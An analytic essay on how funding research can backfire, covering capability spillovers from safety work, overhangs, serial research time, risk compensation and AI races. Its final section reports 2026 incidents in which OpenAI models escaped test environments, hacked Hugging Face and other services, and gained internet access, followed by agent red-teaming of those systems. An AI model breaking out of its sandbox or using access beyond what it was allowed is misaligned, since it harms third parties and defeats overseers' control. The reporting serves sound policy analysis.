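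Some spillovers are predictable because one technology is a step towards another, or makes it an obvious next project. Bostrom calls this technology coupling. His example in *Superintelligence* is whole brain emulation, copying a brain in software by scanning it in fine detail and simulating its cells' activity.

Pursuing brain emulation as a route to machine intelligence, on the grounds that a copied human mind would have human motives, could produce a more dangerous technology first. Long before anyone could copy a whole brain, the research would reveal much about how parts of it process information. An AI developer could combine those partial findings with ordinary software to build a brain-inspired system. Such a system might lack human motives, and its makers might not fully understand it.

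Suppose emulation would be 10 units better than what would happen without the push, and brain-inspired AI 8 units worse. The chance of reaching emulation first must then be about 44 per cent for the push to break even, since 0.44 × 10 roughly equals 0.56 × 8. Below that, the push does harm on average, even if everyone involved is aiming for emulation. Today's leading AI systems came from training large neural networks on huge datasets, with only loose inspiration from neuroscience, so the example is now more useful as a model for similar cases than as a forecast.

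The sensor project could contain a similar step. To distinguish dangerous pathogens from harmless ones, the sensor might need software that predicts from a virus's genetic code how easily it spreads. An attacker could use the same software to design a virus. Suppose the software takes the first 400 of the 1,000 units of work that the sensor needs:

| | With the grant | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction software ready | After 2.3 years | After 3.8 years |
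| Sensor ready | After 6.3 years | After 8.5 years |
| Time with software but no sensor | 4.0 years | 4.7 years |

The grant brings the dangerous software forward by about a year and a half, but it also shortens the time that attackers have the software before hospitals have the sensor. The foundation could do better if its researchers can complete the other 600 units first. The software and the sensor would then arrive together, unless someone else builds the software sooner.

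### Safety research that makes AI more capable

Safety research can also make AI systems more capable, a side effect known as a capability externality. Hendrycks and Mazeika discuss this in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), a guide to judging how a research project might affect existential risk. They want researchers to improve safety relative to general capabilities such as reasoning, planning and following clear instructions, and they warn against advancing capabilities in the name of safety.

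Truthfulness illustrates the difficulty. Hendrycks and Mazeika treat it as a mixture of accuracy, calibration and honesty. A calibrated model is correct in about 70 per cent of the answers it gives with 70 per cent confidence, and an honest one doesn't assert what it takes to be false. They count calibration and honesty as safety goals but accuracy as a capability, because a model that gets more facts right is also more useful for almost everything else, including capability research. A team could therefore raise a model's truthfulness score by giving it more knowledge. Many safety benchmarks have this weakness, and critics make a related complaint about RLHF.

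Interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained models, has led to at least one documented externality. In 2022 Olsson and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, described induction heads, components of a language model that find an earlier appearance of the current word and copy whatever followed it. If a text mentions "Dr Alvarez" and later says "Dr", an induction head makes "Alvarez" a more likely next word.

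Later that year, Fu, Dao and colleagues used this finding in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, a paper on state-space models, which are an alternative to the transformer, the standard design for language models, and can process long texts with less computation. The team tested existing state-space models on a simple task based on induction heads and on a related memory task. The models did badly, so the team designed a new component to fix this. A small model that combined this component with two layers from the standard design predicted web text better than a comparable transformer.

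The designers described how they used the interpretability finding, which is stronger evidence of a spillover than a citation alone. It is weaker evidence of how much the finding mattered, because the team might have discovered the same weakness using only the related memory task, which came from earlier work unrelated to safety.

One reply to these worries is that safety research contributes very little to total progress in AI. According to Glass.ai's count, about 3 per cent of employees at four leading developers work full time on safety. If each of them accidentally contributes a quarter as much to capabilities as the average employee outside safety, safety staff would be responsible for about 0.8 per cent of progress in capabilities. Over ten years, that would bring more powerful systems forward by about a month.

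The assumptions could be too favourable, since Glass.ai may have undercounted safety staff and many of the other employees do no research. If safety staff made up 10 per cent of researchers and contributed half as much to capabilities as their colleagues, they would bring systems forward by about six months over the decade. One unusually fertile result could also cause most of the acceleration, which an average would not show. Still, safety researchers presumably produce much of the progress in safety, so a funder has to weigh a month or six months of acceleration against what would be lost without their work.

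Anthropic's 2026 figures on research compute partly account for the overlap between safety and capabilities research by leaving projects that serve both aims equally out of the safety total. But the figures can't measure how much a project that was purely about safety later helps someone build a better model.

A more direct method is to train two models that differ only in whether they use a particular finding, then calculate how much extra compute the weaker one would need to match the other. Davidson and colleagues used such a measure, called compute-equivalent gain, in 2023 to study improvements that developers make after a model's initial training. If a safety finding is worth 2 per cent more compute, a developer whose compute triples every year would otherwise get the same gain in about a week, so the finding brings its models forward by about a week. That lead lasts only until somebody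 else would have made the same discovery.

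## Whether speed gained now is lost later

The foundation's staff now estimate that the grant would bring the sensor forward by about two and a quarter years. Some or all of that gain could disappear if the sensor has to wait for something the grant doesn't speed up, or if progress slows once the recruits have solved the easy problems.

### Waiting for something else

Suppose a sensor needs a coating that captures viruses from the air, and a trial that shows hospitals how to respond to its alarms. Two teams work side by side, and hospitals can't use the sensor until both have finished. The coating team expects to finish in month 60, but then finds a result that saves it 12 months. How much sooner the sensor arrives depends on the trial:

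| Trial finishes | Sensor ready without the result | Sensor ready with it | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 40 | Month 60 | Month 48 | 12 months |
| Month 54 | Month 60 | Month 54 | 6 months |
| Month 66 | Month 66 | Month 66 | None |

A bottleneck is binding if finishing it sooner would finish the whole project sooner. If the trial ends in month 40, the coating is binding throughout, and if the trial ends in month 66, the trial is binding throughout. If the trial couldn't start until the coating was ready, the full 12 months would always carry through to the end date.

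With the grant, the sensor research takes about 6.3 years instead of 8.5. If regulators can't approve any device of this kind until year eight, hospitals get the sensor only half a year sooner. If approval isn't possible until year nine, the grant doesn't change the date.

Attackers don't have to wait for regulators. In the earlier example, the project's virus-prediction software was ready after 2.3 years with the grant and 3.8 without it. If approval takes nine years either way, attackers have the software for 6.7 years before hospitals have the sensor, compared with 5.2 years without the grant. The grant originally shortened this gap by about eight months, but with a fixed approval time it lengthens the gap by a year and a half. The foundation would do better to pay for work on approval first.

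### Using up the easy problems

A push can also speed up a field now and slow it down later, through what Christiano called depletion. Suppose a company would have joined sensor research at the start of year 6 without the grant, adding 40 units of work a year. With the grant, the recruits have by then found the solutions the company hoped to patent, so it never joins. The grant then saves only about 1.4 of the roughly 7.7 years the sensor would have taken without it.

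Depletion in a dangerous field could be beneficial if it uses up an overhang, which is unused potential, such as cheap hardware or untried methods, that allows a sudden jump once someone exploits it. If someone is going to exploit the overhang eventually, it may be safer for them to do so early, while the jump is still small. Speeding up the dangerous field would then do less harm than it seems to.

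Christiano made this argument in 2023 about language-model agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a task in a series of steps. Companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models. If they spent only millions on agents, he argued, a little extra money could later make AI much more capable very quickly. He thought investing more in agents sooner would use up the easy improvements and significantly slow later progress. He guessed that advancing AI by one day through better agents would slow later progress by half a day, though he was sympathetic to estimates from zero to 0.9 days.

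He also guessed that an extra day once AI is very powerful is worth about two days now. Researchers would then be studying systems closer to the ones they worry about, and governments seem to respond mainly to what AI can already do. If c is the fraction of a day that comes back and v is the value of a later day compared with a present one, then

net effect of advancing AI by one day = cv − 1

With v at 2, the gain and the loss cancel out when c is 0.5. The push loses a full day when c is zero and gains the equivalent of 0.8 of a day when c is 0.9. So Christiano's range runs from clear harm to clear benefit. He leaned slightly towards benefit for a separate reason, which is that people can read and check the steps an agent takes. Still, he strongly discouraged anyone from speeding up agents as a way to improve safety.

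Speed gained now cannot be lost later in every area of AI. If every part of AI moved forward by a day, powerful systems would arrive one day sooner, so c must average zero. Christiano expected c to be positive in neglected areas, where later investment can expand easily, and negative in crowded ones. He put c well below zero for better and more plentiful computing hardware. A funder who uses the overhang argument therefore has to show that the area is neglected.

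Christiano was right that companies would invest in agents. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them. But this makes his estimate of half a day look optimistic, because agents that do AI research can speed up the whole field. The figure is still a guess, since nobody can observe how fast AI would have moved if companies had neglected agents for longer. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) leaves open whether AI research is already getting harder, as research in other fields has, or whether automation will raise its productivity first.

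### When closing an overhang early helps

The case for closing an overhang is clearest in a thought experiment from the debate over Christiano's view. In it, a dangerous AI system is certain to arrive in ten years, and someone presses a button that produces five years of progress at once. Progress then stops for five years before resuming on its old course. The dangerous system still arrives in year 10, but safety researchers have had five extra years with models they would otherwise have first seen in year 5.

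Real pushes rarely work like this button. The speed gained by closing the overhang early is lost later only if someone would have closed it anyway before the dangerous system arrived, and if closing it early attracts no extra money and produces no extra insight. But an impressive demonstration tends to bring in investors, and people who work with a better model for longer may learn how to improve it. If the overhang is the only thing holding back the dangerous system, closing it early brings the system forward by the full amount.

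It can be hard to tell, even afterwards, whether an overhang would have closed soon. One disputed case is chain-of-thought prompting, or getting a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Critics of the overhang argument say that only a small circle of users knew the technique for a few years, and that this greatly slowed progress. Christiano replied that people discovered it independently several times within two months of the 2020 release of the language model GPT-3. He thought it spread slowly because few people had access to GPT-3 and the technique didn't yet work very well. If he is right, publicising it earlier would have made little difference until the models improved.

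If the pace of progress depends only on the level a field has already reached, an advance saves exactly as much time as everyone else would have needed to make it. The time saved then stays the same, contrary to critics' argument that small advances compound into large ones. A finding worth 2 per cent more compute saves more chips as compute grows, but if it brings the next model forward by a week, each later milestone also arrives only a week early. The time saved shrinks if later steps have to wait for something else, such as a new chip factory, and grows if the finding attracts investment.

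### What happened after real delays

If overhangs usually end in a jump, a technology should improve rapidly once a war or a ban stops holding it back. *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, a 2023 AI Impacts post, looks for this pattern in several hundred graphs from 21 case studies and a database of 135 entries, most of which record a technology's cost and production over time. To count as an example, a technology had to show a steady trend, a pause with an outside cause, and then rapid growth back to the trend.

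The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the war turned industry to other work, but engineers kept improving engines and developed the jet engine. Private buyers couldn't easily get one until after 1958. A jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963, and two years of very fast progress followed. The record didn't quite return to its old trend, and then progress paused again. Few people spent much money on the record, and in a more important field somebody might have tried a jet engine sooner.

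Optical cables did catch up fully after a pause, but the pause had a technical cause. One generation of cables needed three changes to work together, while most had needed only one. The pause is therefore an example of a bottleneck, and is weak evidence about what happens when a ban ends.

The other cases look even less like an overhang. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper to make, although the author found no good data on costs. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences temporarily banned experiments that join DNA from different sources. Strict guidelines replaced the ban after a conference the next year, and the rules are still tighter than they were before 1974.

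AI Impacts suggests several reasons why fields rarely catch up after a pause. Governments often extend temporary bans or replace them with other restrictions. Investors lose interest, and students choose other careers. The field's suppliers may also slow down, since a pause in AI would remove one of the largest markets for advanced chips.

Readers proposed a counterexample in the comments on a copy of the post *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*. The Washington Naval Treaty restricted battleship building between the world wars, and the United States then built warships at an extraordinary rate. One reader counted each smaller aircraft carrier as 30 per cent of a full-sized one and found that the American fleet had grown more than eightfold by 1945. The post's author then checked figures on total tonnage, which seemed to show that the American navy and perhaps the Italian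 one had caught up, but not those of other great powers. He concluded that no available dataset was accurate even to within a factor of two. The treaty is also weak evidence because a country at war with Japan would have built many ships even without the earlier limit.

This history is a good reason to doubt that delayed technologies usually jump back to their old trend. It is weaker evidence against a partial recovery, which is all Christiano's argument requires. Suppose a field loses five years and then runs 10 per cent faster than its old pace for ten years. It recovers one of the five, but on a graph this could look like ordinary growth. AI Impacts researchers also checked whether a large advance slowed later progress and saw no sign that it did, but their check was preliminary and unpublished, with little data and no rigorous statistics. For now, a funder who speeds up a dangerous field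 shouldn't count on a later slowdown to offset much of the speedup.

### Research that more people can't hurry

Even if half of the lost time came back, losing the other half could matter a great deal to research that needs many years in a row. Serial time is the calendar time that a line of research needs however many people work on it. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to align AI, built a toy model around it in 2022. He was replying to researchers who defend their work by saying that it advances alignment more than capabilities.

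In the model, aligning advanced AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces that can be done in parallel, so 180 people could finish them in five years. Soares thought it more realistic to imagine 1,800 people working for ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time, which also comes to 900 person-years. The other 100 form four 25-year chunks, which can also run in parallel, but adding people can't shorten any of them.

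Suppose advanced AI is 26 years away. If the four chunks start now, they will finish in 25 years, one year before AI arrives. Research that brings AI forward by two years leaves only 24, so none of the four will be ready in time. In the model, this is fatal even if that research also completes all 900 person-years of the parallel work.

Soares thought that researchers could largely study the behaviour of AI systems in parallel, because many people can make observations at once. Theoretical work is more serial. A field may need to train a generation of researchers in a flawed framework before some of them can see what is wrong with it and replace it. If many talented people joined only in the last few years before advanced AI, they would then come too late. Soares considered even 25 years fairly fast for this kind of progress.

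Losing two years changes the outcome only if AI would otherwise have arrived between 25 and 27 years from now. If AI is 40 years away, there is still plenty of time for the serial work, and if it is 20 years away, that work would have been late anyway.

A funder who doesn't know when AI will arrive can still estimate the chance that the work will be finished in time. Suppose AI is equally likely to arrive at any time between 10 and 60 years from now, and the serial work has a 70 per cent chance of being ready by then. A push that brings every possible date forward by two years lowers that chance to 66 per cent. If the push also raises the chance of finishing the parallel work in time from 50 to 60 per cent, and the two chances are independent, the chance of finishing everything rises from 35 to about 40 per cent. The push does harm if the parallel work was already likely to be finished in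 time. If its chance rises from 90 to 92 per cent, the chance of finishing everything falls from 63 to about 61 per cent. Soares thinks the second case is the real one because he believes the serial work is the bottleneck.

One objection is that alignment may not need such long chains. Researchers may never have a complete theory, but their practical methods may be good enough for the next generation of systems, which could then help them develop methods for the one after. This would work only if the methods for each generation were ready before the systems were, which might require developers to wait.

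Capability research may have serial parts as well. If developers are waiting three years for a chip factory, a training method that a safety team publishes in the meantime may not make advanced AI arrive any sooner. The model assumes that two years have been lost, and a funder has to check whether the research would bring advanced AI forward by that much. Someone as pessimistic as Soares could answer that developers may need no new theory and can reach advanced AI by improving current methods.

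Empirical work may also show which problems deserve 25 years of effort. A theorist who spends ten years on the wrong framework has only 16 left, too few for a 25-year chain. Tests on real systems might have exposed the mistake sooner. Some parallel work is therefore more valuable than the model implies, though this doesn't justify every advance in capabilities that makes new tests possible.

Soares favoured some theoretical alignment work even though it might also advance capabilities, partly because it used the scarce serial time well. But he warned that an unusual idea that succeeds can bring AI forward by more, because other people are less likely to have the same idea a few months later.

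### What automated researchers change

AI agents could supply far more researchers than Soares's model allows for, but greater numbers alone would not help much. In his model, each piece of the parallel part takes five years, so 18,000 agents working at human speed would still need five years to finish it. Agents working at ten times human speed would help more. They would finish a piece in six months and a 25-year chain in two and a half years, if the work consists entirely of thinking.

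Experiments can't always speed up as much as AI agents' thinking. Chan and colleagues note that the training run for a leading AI model can take three months or more. A line of research that needs 20 such runs, each depending on the last, would take at least five years however fast the agents think. Developers may be able to shorten that time by making training more efficient or by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained. Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence on how much training time limits research speed.

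Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, modelled when the US Air Force should pay for competing projects at the same time, and found the case strongest in the early, cheap stages of a programme that needed large technical advances. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020) similarly argues that money speeds up a crash programme to build advanced AI less when people must solve problems in a fixed order, or when it takes a long time to learn whether an idea works.

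Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, applies this to automated research. Trammell, who is head of economics at Epoch AI, points out that standard growth models let progress go as fast as you like if you add enough researchers. He objects that no number of today's engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. They have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. He therefore proposes a ceiling:

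effective research = the smaller of (researchers available, researchers the field can use at once)

Suppose a company has 1,000 agents but can coordinate only 300 without their repeating one another's work. Adding another 1,000 agents would not help, but a better way of dividing the work that raised the limit to 400 would increase useful work by a third. Trammell calls such methods parallelization technology and gives Anthropic's software for running teams of agents as an example.

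The consequences depend on how fast the ceiling rises. If it keeps up with the supply of effective researchers, the usual forecasts of runaway AI progress are unaffected. If it rises more slowly than that supply but faster than technology in general, progress still runs away, but more slowly. If it rises just fast enough for steady exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

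Agents may be much easier to coordinate than people, because a new copy can start with everything the others know. Trammell expects this to cause a large one-time increase in how many can work together, but not to remove the ceiling. Copies of the same model also tend to make the same mistakes. He suggests measuring the ceiling by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time, and seeing at what size extra agents mostly repeat work. The ceiling is plausible, but we won't know how much it matters until someone does this well.

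Tasks that only people can do impose another limit. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats the strength of such bottlenecks as one of three things that determine how much AI speeds up a field, along with the share of tasks AI performs and how productive it is at them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives a maximum for research capacity, however much computing a company adds:

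maximum capacity = L × (1/(1 − a))^(1/(1 − σ))

When the elasticity of substitution between research tasks is below 1, the tasks that AI can't do limit how much research capacity a given amount of human labour can support. If AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks and the elasticity is 0.5, capacity can't exceed 100 times the human level. If the elasticity is zero, meaning that no task can substitute for another, the limit is ten times. More capable AI raises the limit by taking over more of the tasks.

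Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. In their simulation, automating all software research and 5 per cent of research in other sectors produces explosive growth within six years. The model is simple, but it shows why today's bottlenecks may not last.

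Soares's argument depends most on how fast the agents are. Suppose trustworthy agents that think ten times as fast as people arrive in year 20, and dangerous AI arrives in year 24. People have done 20 years of a 25-year chain when the agents arrive, and the agents need only six months for the rest, so the two lost years are no longer fatal. But the agents would presumably speed up capability research too, so dangerous AI might arrive well before year 24. Christiano made a similar point about his own estimate. AIs that do research make later time more valuable, but they also make it harder to get that time back, and he thought the two effects cancelled out.

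Protection against pathogens has a further disadvantage. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but viruses spread by themselves, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to each patient. Sensors also take time to deploy. Suppose agents cut the research behind both the pathogen kit and the sensor to one year, but hospitals then need three years to buy and install the sensors. Attackers would have the kit during those three years, and more sensor researchers would not shorten that wait. The foundation would achieve more by paying for factories and installation.

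## How competitors and users respond to progress on safety

A virology laboratory with good sensors may run more experiments, or riskier ones. Economists call this risk compensation, which means taking part of a gain in safety as extra speed, performance or activity. The foundation's calculations have mostly assumed that people will use a safer technology just as they used the old one. The standard example in *Notes on risk compensation*, a post about risks from AI, comes from the economist Sam Peltzman, who argued in 1975 that drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. The evidence for a large effect is apparently strongest in NASCAR, the American stock-car series, where going slightly faster can win a race.

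### How much extra activity cancels a safety gain

Suppose a country's virology laboratories run 100 risky experiments a year, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of causing an outbreak. Sensors then halve that chance by letting staff isolate exposed colleagues sooner.

total risk = number of experiments × risk per experiment

| Experiments a year | Risk per experiment | Expected outbreaks in a century | Change in total risk |
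|---|---|---|---|
| 100, without sensors | 0.1% | 10 | |
| 100 | 0.05% | 5 | Down by half |
| 150 (50 per cent more) | 0.05% | 7.5 | Down by a quarter |
| 200 (twice as many) | 0.05% | 10 | None |
| 250 (150 per cent more) | 0.05% | 12.5 | Up by a quarter |

If the sensors halve the risk per experiment, laboratories would have to run twice as many experiments to cancel the gain. In general, if an advance cuts the risk per experiment by a fraction r, the number of experiments has to reach 1/(1 − r) times its old level to cancel the gain. For sensors that cut the risk by 90 per cent, that means ten times as many experiments. Only growth that the sensors cause offsets their benefit. If the laboratories were going to expand to 150 experiments anyway, the sensors have halved the risk, from 15 outbreaks a century to 7.5.

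Users can also misjudge how much safer they are. If laboratories believe that the sensors cut the risk of each experiment by 80 per cent and run four times as many experiments, they will expect total risk to fall by a fifth, but if the true cut is 50 per cent, total risk will double.

A user can rationally give up more than the whole gain even without misjudging anything. *Notes on risk compensation* demonstrates this with a single AI developer that has no competitors. The developer chooses a level of capability C, measured by how much it benefits if nothing goes wrong. Outsiders do an amount S of safety work. Each extra unit of capability lowers the chance of survival by the same proportion, and doubling S halves that proportion:

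chance of survival = e^(−C/S)

The developer maximises (C + k) × e^(−C/S), where k is how much better it considers life without AI than a catastrophe. Its best choice is C = S − k, or no AI if S is below k. If k and S are both 1, it builds nothing and the risk is zero. When S rises to 2, it builds AI with a 39 per cent risk of catastrophe, and when S rises to 4, the risk is 53 per cent. The developer prefers each outcome to the one before, but other people bear the risk too.

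This result holds only if greater capability always brings further gains. If C can't go above 3, raising S from 4 to 8 lowers the risk from 53 to 31 per cent. The post uses aircraft as a real example of both effects. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and there would be fewer crashes. Once flying was common, further safety work made each flight much safer, since airlines had little to gain by flying recklessly. The post leaves open how large the effect is in AI.

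### Safety and performance in a race

Competition gives people another reason to trade safety for performance. Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, asked whether breakthroughs in AI safety will always lead to safer AI systems. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, set out the equations of a closely related model. In its simplest form, two companies buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety:

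performance = B × (compute spent on performance)^β

safety = A × (compute spent on safety)^α × performance^(−θ)

A and B measure how productive the two kinds of research are, and α and β measure how quickly each responds to more compute. If θ is positive, more powerful systems are harder to make safe. A company's chance of winning is its share of the two companies' total performance. Its safety figure is the odds that it avoids causing a disaster, so a figure of 4 means four chances in five. The winner gets a prize worth 1 if neither company causes a disaster. If either does, neither gets the prize and both lose d.

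Jensen and colleagues used these equations to study the price of compute, but raising A shows what better safety knowledge does. Let α and β be 0.5, d be 0.5, and θ, B and the price of compute be 1. If A rises from 2 to 7, the results are:

| | Before the advance | After it, with the same spending | After both companies adjust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each company's spending on safety | 0.064 | 0.064 | 0.048 |
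| Each company's spending on performance | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.048 |
| Chance of disaster | 36% | 13% | 23% |

The companies give up almost half of the possible gain. Each triples its spending on performance to get ahead, but because both do, each still has an even chance of winning.

Competition can even cancel the whole gain from safety research, according to *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* by Modeling Cooperation, which built the app with Trager. This can happen when companies have been holding back performance for the sake of safety and have plenty of room to increase it. If they are already close to the most powerful system they can build at a reasonable cost, safety research always lowers the risk in the model. A large safety advance may therefore reduce risk where a small one would not. Modeling Cooperation thinks safety research is highly unlikely to raise total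 risk in practice, because that result requires quite restrictive assumptions.

Risk rises more readily in the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022). Two states race to deploy a military technology. In each period a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or, once it knows enough, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Waiting gives it a chance to learn more, and a state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy safely. A disaster lowers both states' payoffs by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by e, called enmity.

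In their low-enmity example, e is 0.3, the weaker version has a 5 per cent risk of disaster each time, and one state starts ahead. The last column below follows from their values and uses the safest stable outcome if there are several.

| Risk from the most powerful version, each time | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | Both wait; if they draw level, both deploy the weaker version | 4% |
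| 18% | Only the leader deploys, using the weaker version; if they draw level, both deploy the most powerful | 9% |
| 15% | Both always deploy the most powerful version | 16% |
| 6% | Both always deploy the most powerful version | 6% |

Research that cuts the risk of the most powerful version from 25 to 15 per cent makes a disaster four times as likely, because both states stop being cautious. Once they have stopped, every further improvement in safety makes a disaster less likely. Greater enmity between the states makes the race more dangerous overall, but it also makes safety research more likely to help, because the states were already less inclined to hold back.

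Better safety knowledge tends to lower total risk when people are already doing as much as they can, and may raise it when fear of an accident has been restraining them. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share a partial result until they can make the technology much safer, or should work on a less powerful version that states might adopt instead. But waiting leaves everyone in more danger if rivals were going to deploy anyway. Limiting activity is more dependable. If regulators cap risky experiments at 100 a year, for example, halving the risk of each one halves the total risk.

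A funder could try to avoid the problem by supporting only the most careful developer. Jensen and colleagues found that this usually helps when one developer takes safety much more seriously than its rival and only the winner can cause a disaster. When the two differ only slightly in how seriously they take safety, a subsidy often makes things worse, because the rival spends less effort on safety to keep up. They tested these claims by computer for many combinations of parameter values but did not prove them.

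There is little direct evidence on how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants often chose unsafe development even when it carried the highest risk to themselves. But the race was short and the risk fell on the person who took it, whereas an AI disaster could harm everyone. The result supports the idea that people will accept danger to avoid losing, but a funder can't use it to estimate how much of a safety gain AI companies would give up.

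### Would a technical fix weaken climate policy?

Climate researchers have tested a similar worry more directly. Critics fear that research on solar geoengineering (cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight) or carbon removal (taking carbon dioxide out of the air) will weaken efforts to cut emissions. They usually call this moral hazard, although Wagner, in *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering*, thinks "crowding out" is a better name. He considers the effect clearly real and expects vested interests to use geoengineering as an excuse for cutting emissions less.

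Experiments with the public have mostly failed to find the effect. *Presenting Balanced Geoengineering Information Has Little Effect on Mitigation Engagement* (2022) reports a test on Facebook with about 340,000 people. The researchers compared messages about solar geoengineering or carbon removal with ordinary climate messages, and measured whether people then supported the work of a large American environmental charity. The geoengineering messages mostly neither discouraged nor motivated people, except when they used extreme messengers or framings.

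*Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering* (Cherry, Kroll and colleagues, 2023) describes a game in which group members with different circumstances decided how much to cut emissions and whether to use geoengineering. The study found no evidence that having the option of geoengineering weakened efforts to cut emissions, and its results suggested the opposite. Perhaps people who find geoengineering frightening work harder to make it unnecessary.

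Expecting moral hazard may itself do harm. *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game* reports that this expectation undermined groups' efforts to prevent a simulated climate disaster in games where one player acted as the policymaker. A foundation could make a similar mistake if it withholds a useful sensor because laboratories might become careless.

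These studies are reassuring about the public but provide little evidence about governments. A Facebook user deciding whether to support a charity doesn't have to protect a coal industry or balance a budget. Better measures of individual behaviour don't solve this problem. In *Moral hazards and solar radiation management* (2024), Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo recorded donations, clicks on petitions and support for a carbon tax among 2,284 Americans. All of these can influence a government, but a finance minister who hopes to postpone an unpopular tax may respond to geoengineering very differently from the average voter. The Facebook result also doesn't rule out Wagner's concern, because an oil company is unlikely to present the technology in a balanced way.

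Adaptation to climate change, such as building sea walls, raises the same question. Issues in Science and Technology's *Solar Climate Intervention* points out that the moral hazard argument assumes decision-makers trade off one way of reducing risk against another. By that logic, a sea wall should also weaken the case for cutting emissions. People now widely accept adaptation, partly because emission cuts have fallen short. Neither fact shows whether governments would have cut emissions more if they couldn't have built sea walls.

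*Research on Solar Climate Intervention Is the Best Defense Against Moral Hazard*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, argues for studying solar geoengineering anyway. If emission cuts prove inadequate, it might be the only way to avert catastrophic harm, so people need to know whether it works, how safe it is and what it costs. Research could also reduce false confidence by exposing the technology's limits. Likewise, a laboratory that knows how often its sensors miss a leak has less reason to quadruple its experiments.

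### When restraint moves work to rivals

A company can also respond to danger by slowing down, but its rivals may then do some of the work it gives up, which economists call leakage. Suppose a company cancels 100 units of risky research, and rivals who hire its staff and win its customers do 40 more units than they otherwise would. Leakage is then 40 per cent, and total research falls by 60 units. If the rivals are less careful and each unit of their work carries twice the risk, total risk falls by only 20 per cent of the amount the company cut, and at 50 per cent leakage it would not fall at all.

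The forum post *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)* (p(doom) is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe) argues that safety research can cause leakage. Careful companies adopt the findings and bear the cost. They may also turn down profitable contracts, which leaves them with less revenue and investment. Reckless companies ignore the findings and gain an advantage. The argument is strongest for expensive methods that customers don't notice. A method that makes a product more reliable could instead win customers for the company that adopts it.

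Moving work to rivals may also change how carefully it is done. In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and co-authors, summarised by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy, resources that AI companies spend on speed can't go to safety. The model, presented in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), implies that splitting the same resources among more companies shifts them towards speed. If a cautious company's researchers scattered among several competitors, the industry might become less careful even if it didn't grow.

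If the leading company slows down, its closest rival may catch up. In Stafford and colleagues' model of competing states, this makes a disaster less likely when enmity is high and the rival was already strong enough to gamble on an unsafe version, because a state that has caught up can be more careful. When enmity is moderate or the rival is weak, catching up makes a disaster more likely, because a state that had nearly given up starts to compete.

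### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI interrupted its training twice in 2026. In July its models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), four other services. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It then checked each kind of work and let some of it resume under new controls.

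For two weeks, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, on the latest models it meant to release. On 18 August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller runs and evaluations continued. A second reason for caution was that Astra, a forthcoming model, might have reached a level of skill in cyberattacks that OpenAI classes as critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was also revising its main safety document.

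OpenAI wrote that the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It prioritized moving safety and alignment work to the more secure systems, so the pause probably slowed capability research more than safety research.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September after another escape, in which a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that reinforcement learning and internal use of the models resumed on 1 October. An 11-day pause would have begun on 20 September, although NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the escape to 2 September.

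During the pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to attack its research systems. The agents found ways to escape their test environments and reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed the flaws. OpenAI then resumed training with internet access blocked. But on 22 October, three weeks after the restart, the AI safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems.

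OpenAI's example may have made it easier for Anthropic to delay training its next model later in the year. But the two companies were building similar systems and faced similar dangers, so Anthropic might have delayed when it did even if OpenAI had never paused.

Leakage would be equally hard to prove. A competitor that released a new model during OpenAI's 11-day pause would almost certainly have trained it beforehand, since training takes months. Competitors also had little time to order more chips or recruit OpenAI's staff. OpenAI may have since made up some of the lost work, as could happen after any pause.

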